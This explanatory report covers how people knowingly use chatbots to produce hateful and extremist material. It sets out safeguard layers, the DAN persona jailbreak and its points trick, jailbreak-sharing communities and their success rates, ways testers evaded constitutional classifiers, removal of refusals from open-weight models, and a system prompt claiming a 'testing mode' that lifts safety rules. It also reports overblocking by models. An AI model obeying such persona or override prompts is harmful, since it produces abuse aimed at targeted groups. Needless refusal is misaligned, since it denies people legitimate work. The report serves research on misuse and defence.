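# How people knowingly use chatbots to produce extremist and abusive material

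## What knowing misuse is and how chatbots are meant to refuse

In knowing misuse of a chatbot, a person who understands that they are talking to a machine (a knowing user) deliberately tries to get prohibited material from it, such as hate speech, terrorist propaganda, threats or sexual images of real people. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce plausible replies to what people type. Some chatbots also make pictures. Developers train their chatbots to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards. Knowing users ask anyway in the hope that the safeguards fail, find ways around them, or use chatbots that have none.

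In knowing misuse, the user understands what they are using the chatbot to make, and the harm falls on someone else, such as the family whose religion a leaflet vilifies, the woman in a fake nude, or the teenager the propaganda is meant to recruit. Much of the worry about chatbots concerns a different problem, in which users are harmed because they mistake a bot for a human or come to trust one that agrees with everything they say. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) studied this kind of risk to users in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that works on extremism. They posed as users drifting toward antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, and graded whether ten chatbots discouraged or encouraged them.

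OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has an example of each kind of user. One confides that they have been considering joining ISIS, and the recommended reply gives facts about the group, warns of the legal consequences and suggests talking to someone they trust. Another wants a pamphlet to convince young people to join, and the model should refuse. The same person can be both kinds of user, since someone who comes for propaganda may leave more convinced of it. But measures that protect the wavering user may not stop the pamphlet. Disclosure rules, for instance, are laws or policies that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content, but the person requesting the pamphlet already knows they are using a chatbot.

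### What counts as extremist or toxic

Extremist content, such as propaganda and manifestos, promotes or justifies violence or hatred for an ideological cause. Toxic content is a broader category that includes hateful, threatening, harassing or sexually abusive material, whether or not it is ideological. A neo-Nazi recruiting leaflet is both extremist and toxic, while a fake nude of a classmate is toxic but usually has no political content.

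Developers set their own rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services for threats and harassment, for non-consensual intimate content, and for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". They don't name hate speech that neither threatens anyone nor calls for violence, but the *Model Spec* covers it by instructing the model, rather than users, not to produce slurs, insults or dehumanizing language about people's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, dates to November 12, 2026, is worded more broadly. It forbids users to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism, terrorism or "hateful behavior", promote discrimination on grounds that include caste and national origin, bully or humiliate individuals, or make intimate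 images of people without their consent.

Hardly anyone defends using a chatbot to write an extremist recruiting pamphlet. People disagree about text that contains hateful words for some other purpose. A historian needs to quote slogans, a novelist needs a fascist character to talk like a fascist, and a campaigner has to repeat some of a claim to rebut it.

OpenAI judges most of these cases by how the model presents the material. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that likens an ethnic group to parasites, and for an explanation of the harm, the model may reproduce an antisemitic line from the 1930s, provided that it labels the line as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. Reproducing the line with only a note about its period is a violation. The rule is sensible for a classroom but weak against somebody who wants the line and will delete the explanation. OpenAI also treats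 excessive caution as a mistake, so a model breaks the rules if it declines to write a paragraph criticizing "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules on hateful material explicitly exempt satire or fiction. Anthropic's exemption for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" applies to its rule against impersonation and fake personas, so a satirist who mocks bigotry has to trust that the company won't treat the mockery as promotion. OpenAI's exceptions for extremist and hateful material mention news, history, education and criticism, but art is mentioned only in its rule on erotica and gore.

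OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the model should not supply new disallowed material even for what looks like legitimate research. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorization. An academic who tests without permission whether a chatbot will write antisemitic text may therefore be breaking the same rules as an antisemite who asks for it.

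Whether a chatbot should insult an individual depends on who the target is and what the insult is about. OpenAI's model should roast a short, balding professor who asks to be roasted, but refuse to write taunts aimed at a gay schoolmate.

Another exception depends on uplift, which is what a model's answer adds to what the user could have found by ordinary search. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarize or classify hateful text that the user pastes in, reasoning that a person who already has the text gains little and that content moderators need such help every day. The model may not add anything hateful of its own. Uplift is hard to apply to propaganda, though, because anyone can write a nasty leaflet unaided, so a chatbot is more likely to add fluency, speed or another language than a missing fact.

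### One leaflet and five safeguards

Suppose that a user asks a mainstream chatbot, in plain words, for a leaflet urging neighbors to drive a religious minority out of town.

The first safeguard against a harmful request is safety training, the stage of training that teaches a model which requests to refuse, meaning to decline to do what the user asked. The developer controls this stage and completes it before release, and its results are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. On its own, the model has only the conversation to go on, so it can't tell who is typing or where the pamphlet will end up. For the ISIS pamphlet, OpenAI wants the model to refuse and offer to explain how such pamphlets work and how communities can answer them. The company's example of a wrong answer condemns ISIS and then supplies the first page. Testers use the term compliance when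 a model does what a harmful request asks. Hedged compliance is a reply that starts with a refusal or a warning but still delivers the material, and people who later read the pamphlet don't see that warning.

Safety training works well but not perfectly. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.906 on extremism and 0.982 on hate, where 1 would mean that every reply stayed within policy. An older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, had scored 0.943 and 1.000, so newer models have not always been safer, although differences this small may be noise. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, Astra matches or beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. The report also explains that OpenAI builds the test from conversations its models had been handling badly, which makes failures far more common than in ordinary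 use, and runs it with the models' other safeguards switched off.

A chatbot's refusals can also come from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. The operator may be the developer or another business that has built a product on the developer's model. A recipe app can use the system prompt to keep its chatbot on cooking, which would also rule out the leaflet. Operators can also try to loosen a model's restrictions, so OpenAI ranks its rules on hate and extremism as "root" rules, which no system prompt can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system prompt contains an announcement of a special testing mode and an instruction to ignore all safety policies, and the model is still supposed to refuse. Whether it does depends again on its training. Because the operator normally writes the system prompt in advance, it contains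 nothing about the particular user.

Classifiers are separate models, controlled by the company running the service, that screen requests or answers and can block them. They can check the leaflet both as a request and as finished text, which helps when a harmless-looking request produces a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of specially prompted or trained Claude models that run alongside the conversation, each watching for one type of violation. When one of them detects a likely attempt at spam or malware, for example, the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. OpenAI similarly checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds for its GPT-Live-1 voice models, and can interrupt the model mid-answer.

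It is less clear how much of this screening would block a hateful leaflet. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* lists hate speech among the harms the company expects and detection models among its safety features, but these models flag content, which does not necessarily stop it. The company's *Usage Policy* mentions real-time safeguards "in select domains" and offers vetted users adjusted access in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but does not state whether hate is one of the domains.

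Account monitoring looks for misuse across conversations as well as within them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and trained staff who then read the flagged exchange in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. A novelist might ask for one leaflet but probably wouldn't ask for forty that each name a real town, and only a safeguard that covers multiple conversations can detect that pattern. If the staff find a serious enough breach, OpenAI closes the account, bans the same person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, though users can appeal.

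Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and reversed 42,000 bans. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they don't show how many people lost an account over hate or extremism. A ban also tends to come late, so although it prevents further leaflets, the user may already have printed one.

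The law comes last, and police and courts can apply it only to what somebody brings them, whether a company, a victim or a resident who finds the leaflet on the doormat. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and settles most other cases directly with the user. A vile leaflet might well not meet that threshold if there is no attack behind it. Anthropic undertakes to report any child sexual abuse material it detects, but makes no similar promise about hateful text. Companies' legal duties are also patchy. Dukić and colleagues point out that standalone chatbots in Britain often fall outside the online safety framework, so those rules may place no duty on the company whose chatbot wrote the leaflet.

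All of this assumes that the model runs on a company's computers. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes as a file, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot recall. When the user runs such a model at home, most of the safeguards vanish at once:

- Safety training comes along inside the file, but the user can remove it. Abliteration is the name for altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses, and people share models on which someone else has already done the work.
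- The user writes the system prompt, or leaves it blank.
- No classifier screens anything unless the user installs one.
- There is no account to monitor or close, and no staff to read the conversation.

The law still applies at home, but no company sees what the user is doing, so the police are unlikely to hear of the leaflet before it circulates.

### Three routes to the same output

A finished leaflet looks much the same however its author got it, and yet the ways of getting it call for quite different remedies.

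Sometimes a user asks plainly, without using a trick, and the chatbot complies. This happens either because its safety training failed to make it refuse, or because the developer's rules permit the request and the user's purpose isn't apparent.

Another way is a jailbreak, a request worded to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. When jailbreaks work, it is largely because the model has also learned to be helpful and follow instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid attempting a jailbreak, so a user can lose their account even if the attempt fails. OpenAI says its classifiers make jailbreaks much harder in its live products than in tests of the model alone. But its fixed set of test attacks covers biological, violent and cyber risks, not hate speech.

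The remaining route is a system without meaningful safeguards, either an abliterated model on a home computer or a public website. Dukić and colleagues use the term "fringe chatbots" for services outside the mainstream whose owners moderate them weakly or configure them to allow extremist content. One of the ten chatbots they tested, the social network Gab's Arya, gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for the mainstream chatbots. The researchers posed as people sliding into extremism and did not ask for propaganda, so these figures measure how readily a system goes along with hateful ideas, and only indirectly how often it would write propaganda on demand. Dukić and colleagues attributed the gap more to the systems' design than to what users typed.

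Three questions help to tell such cases apart. The first is whether the user had to get round anything. If a plain request was enough, research on jailbreaks doesn't apply, and the fault lies in the training or the rules. The second is which safeguard failed. A safeguard can fail only if it was in place, and an abliterated model run at home has hardly any left. The third is what stopped the user. It might have been a refusal, a ban, an arrest or boredom. In some cases nothing did, because the user got what they wanted and left.

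## Jailbreak prompts shared by ChatGPT users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within days people were posting screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of answers it was supposed to refuse to give. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who did this. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active posters. Their jobs ranged from senior research scientist to inventory work at a cannabis farm, and they acted mostly out of curiosity and for fun. Each time a large company released a new model, somebody published a weakness in it within hours.

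Users can attack a chatbot just by typing, because it responds to ordinary language. Fooling older machine-learning systems, such as programs that label photographs, took technical skill. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which participants with no computing training managed to jailbreak language models, although participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaks highly tended to do better.

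The best-known early jailbreak gave ChatGPT a persona called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Users pasted in a long message telling the chatbot to play a character free of OpenAI's rules, then addressed their real request to that character. In some versions, the character lost imaginary points for refusing. The method makes sense only if the user knows they are talking to a machine.

### What users shared in the first year

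In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two published datasets. Users had labeled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks over about eight months, first targeting GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

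The researchers then grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread cluster. Its first prompt appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants appeared on Discord and other Reddit forums a month later. The last one in the collection dates from October 11. Shen and colleagues suspect that repeated patches by OpenAI and others ended its use.

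Some users tried to make their jailbreaks last by keeping them secret. On Discord, where outsiders need an invitation, users sharing one cluster of prompts asked others not to post them on public sites, for fear of detection. That cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit. But the general trend was toward open sharing, and from September 2023, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

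To see how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. Thirty of the questions were about hate speech. They put each combination to six models five times, and counted a success if the reply answered the question instead of refusing or talking around it. For hate speech, the models answered this often:

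| Model | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 13% | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 23% | 40% | 87% |
| ChatGLM | 37% | 54% | 95% |
| Vicuna | 33% | 57% | 95% |
| Dolly | 89% | 91% | 96% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually refused questions about hate speech when asked without a jailbreak, so their safety training had some effect. The average jailbreak got an answer more than half the time, and the most effective one almost always did. Dolly, an open-weight model whose developer had skipped the standard training on human feedback, usually answered even without a jailbreak.

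These figures measure how often jailbreaks overcame refusals, not the quality of the resulting propaganda. GPT-4, not extremists, wrote the questions. One of them asked for examples of hate speech against particular ethnic groups, which a teacher or a content moderator might also want. A successful jailbreak also didn't necessarily make the replies abusive. Across all the areas, Google's Perspective tool, which scores text for toxicity, rated only 0.01% of replies to the DAN cluster as toxic, compared with more than 22% for a cluster whose prompts demanded swearing.

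Five of the best prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. On November 6, 2023, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the main jailbreaks across the 13 areas fell from 67% to 10%, and that of the best one fell from nearly 100% to 48%. But the new version answered harmful questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before, and it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request followed one of the jailbreaks that no longer worked. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests.

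Light rewording reversed much of this drop. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words, the highest success rate went back up to 86%. They typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to exceed a prompt's existing success rate.

### Why safety training gives way

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traces jailbreaks to two causes. The first, "competing objectives", arises because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and also penalize it for refusing harmless ones. A jailbreak combines a harmless request with a harmful one, so that refusing the harmful part conflicts with the model's training on the harmless part. DAN did this by asking the chatbot to play a character, which is an ordinary request, and its imaginary points system added more pressure to comply. A claim that the material is for teaching or research can work the same way.

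The second cause is "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from a huge range of text, so it can understand requests phrased in many ways. Its safety training uses far fewer examples, so it never learns to refuse some of the phrasings it can understand. This would explain why changing a few words could make a jailbreak that had stopped working effective again. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents evidence that the problem persists by showing that techniques that fail against a model individually can succeed in combination.

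More examples should help with the second cause, at least until somebody finds another unfamiliar phrasing. The first is harder to remove, because a chatbot that didn't follow instructions would be useless. Training harder on refusal has a drawback too. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, explains that the people who rate a model's answers weigh several qualities at once and often disagree, but the usual training method combines their judgments into a single score. Making a model safer can therefore make it less useful, and a developer who keeps adding weight to safety tends to end up with a model that refuses too much.

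### What a hundred attempts are worth

A safeguard that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, that chance is about 18% after ten attempts, 51% after 35, and 87% after 100.

A person who wants one leaflet needs only one successful attempt. If a developer cuts the chance of success per attempt (*p*) to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls back to 18%, but in 1,000 attempts it is still 86%.

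Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Repeating the same request helps much less than the formula predicts. Suppose the success rate is 2% because two requests in a hundred always work and the other 98 never do. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it a hundred times still has only a 2% chance of success. The jailbreaks that OpenAI defeated in November 2023 were close to this extreme, since the new model refused them whatever question followed.

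Users who learn from each refusal and change their approach can do much better. They can also copy prompts that have worked for others. In the first year, a few hundred accounts searched for such prompts, but anyone who found their posts could start with one that worked. The calculation then describes everyone's combined attempts, and the person who wants the leaflet may need only one. Users can also switch chatbots. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several more, so the weakest available model matters a great deal.

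Account monitoring lowers the chance that a user who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure carries a 1% chance that the company closes the account. Even with unlimited attempts, the user's chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67%. If the chance of a ban is 5% per failure, it drops to 29%. A user can start again by opening a new account. Sharing prompts also has a drawback for users, because the company can read the same forums. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

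### Constitutional classifiers

Classifiers only screen content, so they don't have to balance helping against refusing as the model does. Even so, two of the three early classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 made little difference. Those two, from Together and Nvidia, cut the success rates of both the average and the best hate-speech jailbreak by less than one percentage point. OpenAI's own moderation tool, which has a category for hate, cut the average jailbreak's success rate by 15 points and the best one's by 47.

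Anthropic's later design is much stronger. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written account of which kinds of content are harmful and which are permissible. They use it to generate many artificial examples of both kinds, then train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. If a new threat appears, the company can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

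*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, attacked this kind of system and then rebuilt it. They asked testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The test had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 695,000 queries, the testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities, or about one per 53,000 queries. Each drew substantial detail on more than five of the eight questions.

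Some of the attacks scattered the harmful request through innocent text. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier that saw only the answer found nothing wrong. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with the four or so they would have found at the old rate. Those numbers are small, but fully successful attacks also took longer. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while only one attack on the new system did so, after 100 hours.

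The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks all the traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of them. It can be oversensitive because a flag at this stage doesn't block anything. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes.

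The finished system uses less than a fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier needs. In a trial alongside the live service, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those flags were presumably justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be lower. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

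Attacks that get past classifiers also tend to make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. That drop is a serious obstacle for somebody who needs correct chemistry, but it probably matters less for somebody writing a hateful leaflet, which doesn't have to be correct.

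### Hours for weapons, minutes for the rest

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

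The improvement is narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), reports that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse but closer to 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The talk uses this gap to explain why new models often look robust in their developers' safety reports, yet people on Twitter soon post toxic things the models have written. UK AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests with no jailbreak at all.

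More recent results are mostly about the well-guarded areas. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

An ordinary user couldn't expect to match these times. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt had come to getting past them. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. But the experts were looking for a method that works across many requests, and someone who wants a single leaflet needs one that works only once.

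Safeguards also vary by company. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find on public forums and code sites in about 15 minutes, so the sharing that began with ChatGPT still matters. But FAR.AI tested only whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can be jailbroken cheaply for those purposes may well be as easy to jailbreak for hateful material, but the results don't establish this. They are even weaker evidence of how the two most resistant models would handle requests for propaganda.

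### Why hate gets less protection

The published evidence for constitutional classifiers concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which were the subject of both the constitution and the questions in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues. Newer releases have extended safeguards mainly to hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards for "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, then tailored the safeguards to the models' capabilities. Neither company has published comparable evidence that a classifier for hate would withstand a determined user.

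The reported gains follow the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 Anthropic described its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult to break, while its new models performed much like the old ones on prompts related to its general Usage Policy. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had maintained its predecessors' high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests. Scores on single requests don't measure how well a model holds up against repeated attempts.

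The technique could cover hate as well as weapons if a company wrote a constitution for it. Companies have concentrated on harms where one failure might kill a great many people and where a model could help an attacker a lot. Racist leaflets don't fit either condition very well. UK AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on the effort and resources put into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. If so, safeguards against hateful material will not get stronger just because models improve.

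Hateful text is also harder to screen without blocking legitimate work. UK AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when few people make similar requests for benign reasons. Very few people have an innocent need for nerve agent instructions, but historians, novelists and moderators all have reasons to ask for hateful text.

Even an accurate classifier would block many innocent exchanges. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is an attempt to get hateful propaganda, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly blocking 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million exchanges, it would block 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, or about 11 innocent exchanges for every bad one blocked. A company might accept that ratio to prevent a chemical attack, but it would be much harder to justify to stop hateful leaflets, especially as many of the blocked users would be people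 who study racism, write about it or are targets of it.

Companies already accept a lot of overblocking in the fields they guard most closely. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Fable 5 handed conversations to an older model over a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic also said it expected Fable 5 to block routine work by security professionals, such as authorized break-in tests, until the company had better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. Such work differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission.

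Anthropic lifts its classifiers' restrictions for some users after manually reviewing their organization's legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security. A laboratory can pass such a review, but a novelist working alone would have little to submit.

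## Who asks for toxic material and why: chat logs, a survey and interviews

Experts who attack a chatbot's safeguards learn what a determined user could get, but not how many people ask for hateful material or why. Chat logs give a rough idea of how many people ask. One large public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. The conversations come from a demonstration page for the open-weight model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers.

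### Insults and requests

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines how often people mistreat chatbots in the 777,453 English conversations, which include about 1.5 million user messages. The study used two detectors. One was a lexicon of word patterns typical of insults, threats, jailbreaks and other pressure on the model. The other was OpenAI's moderation tool, whose ratings of every message come with the data. It looks for sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment and hate, but it can't distinguish an insult to the chatbot from one the user wants the chatbot to write.

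The moderation tool flagged 3.65% of user messages, 2.58% for sexual content and 1.10% for harassment or hate, with some overlap. The lexicon flagged 2.12%, and only about a tenth of those messages also had a harassment or hate flag. The moderation tool misses many jailbreaks because they contain no offensive words, and the lexicon misses polite requests for racist jokes because they contain none of its listed terms.

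Zeng and colleagues then checked 223 messages that had a harassment or hate flag but no match in the lexicon. Of these, 18 (8.1%) were aimed at the chatbot. The rest were mostly requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes and stories, and many followed one stock prompt. An AI model labeled the messages, and one of the researchers relabeled 22 of them and agreed with it every time. Among messages with both a flag and a lexicon match, 35% were aimed at the chatbot. Combining the two samples puts the share at about 13% of all messages flagged for harassment or hate, so most of the people who sent them were asking the chatbot for content, not expressing anger at it.

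Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* after reading 500 highly toxic conversations from the same collection and tracing how the worst message in each came about. Usually the user had demanded or strongly invited it, and models seldom produced toxic messages unprompted. One user had asked for a speech by Hitler about the Jews, and it is unclear from the log whether that person was an admirer, a screenwriter or curious to see what would happen.

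The researchers disagreed with the moderation tool on 8% of the conversations. The tool flagged a programmer who asked how to remove "children", a technical term for parts of a web page. It also gave a score of zero to a request for a sexual story about a 13-year-old girl. Its flags therefore include harmless requests and miss some of the worst ones.

The percentages apply to a website that people visit partly to probe models, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating them as rates for chatbots in general. Repeated messages also inflate the percentages. The lexicon matched 6,403 jailbreak messages, but these contained only 2,199 different texts, and one version of the "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared 191 times. The data include no user identifiers, so a thousand requests for racist jokes could come from a thousand people or a handful.

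### Why some models get more of these requests

The share of conversations in which the user's messages were flagged for harassment or hate varied more than thirteenfold between models, from 0.54% for Anthropic's Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Perhaps some models provoke people, or attract people who already want toxic material.

Zeng and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at when the flagged message came. Nothing the model writes can have provoked the first message of a conversation, because the model hasn't written anything yet. If provocation were the main cause, models should differ most in the messages that follow a reply. They differed most in the opening messages:

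| User messages with a harassment or hate flag | Lowest model | Highest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.20% | 7.03% | 36 |
| Messages after a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 7 |

The gap between the highest and lowest models was still about fifteenfold after the researchers removed duplicate opening messages. They conclude that models with little safety training, including "uncensored" ones, draw such users from the start. Since most of these flags mark requests, the finding is less about hostility than about how people choose a model. Those who want toxic text tend to go to one that seems likely to write it.

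This doesn't absolve the developers of those models, because a model may attract such users by having complied with earlier requests. The pattern also has exceptions. A small version of Vicuna was among the models with the fewest flags, and ChatGLM, which its developer had tuned for conversation, was among those with the most. In some Chatbot Arena sessions, users didn't know which model they were talking to and so couldn't have chosen it, but the data don't show which sessions these were.

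The order of messages also helps distinguish planning from frustration. Jailbreaks and demands were most common in the opening message, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second. Insults and threats rose from 0.84% in the opening message to 1.25% by the twelfth. Somebody who opens with a jailbreak usually had it ready beforehand, whereas somebody who swears at the model after ten replies may have started with an ordinary request.

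### Newer logs

Later collections offer the least evidence on the points most relevant to this question. WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to the publication of their conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first million conversations, in which the rates of flagged text were 5.93% for sexual content, 0.70% for harassment and 0.14% for hate. Sexual content was therefore flagged about 40 times as often as hate.

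A bigger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs until July 2025, but its public version contains only conversations without a toxicity flag (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) puts the missing part at 1.54 million conversations, compared with 3.2 million in the public version. That would make almost a third of the total toxic, far more than any other source suggests.

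Automated traffic may explain some of this. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024. A few scripts that each sent the same request thousands of times could greatly raise the toxic share even if few people were involved.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations with five commercial chatbots, in a period ending in October 2025. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages, with rates ranging from 1.3% on the search tool Perplexity to 4.0% on xAI's Grok. It flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies, about twice the rate for ChatGPT's. On all five chatbots, users whose messages were more toxic tended to get more toxic replies. But the collection includes only conversations that users chose to share through a public link. Someone who had a chatbot write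 threats against a neighbor has good reason not to share them, so the modest rate doesn't prove that such requests have become rarer since 2023.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about jailbreaks fell from 3.8% of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in March 2023 to 0.4% at the end of the period it covers. The novelty may have worn off, or people who still jailbreak chatbots may discuss it elsewhere, as some Discord users were already doing in 2023.

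Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, are a separate case because many of them hardly refuse. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examines user-posted dialogues in which the chatbot's side scored high for harm. Users started the harmful exchange far more often than the chatbots did. The chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassing ones, so these users had little need to work around refusals.

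### Why people try again after a refusal

Chat logs record what people typed but not why, so researchers have to ask them. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, drawn from a representative sample of 3,270 screened in June and July 2024. Respondents said whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether they had tried to get the answer anyway.

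A total of 231 people had tried to overcome a refusal, about a quarter of the regular users and about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal. Roughly half of the 231 had tried only once. They could choose more than one of the three reasons offered: 129 were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Women made up 42% of the regular users but 26% of those who had tried.

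Pushing back against a refusal is evidently ordinary. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". Their definition of jailbreaking covers anything a chatbot declined to do. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The survey didn't ask what kind of material people wanted. "Specific information" might mean a song lyric, a drug dose or an ex-partner's address. None of the listed reasons involved hurting anyone, and although respondents could write in their own, few people would volunteer that they wanted to hurt someone.

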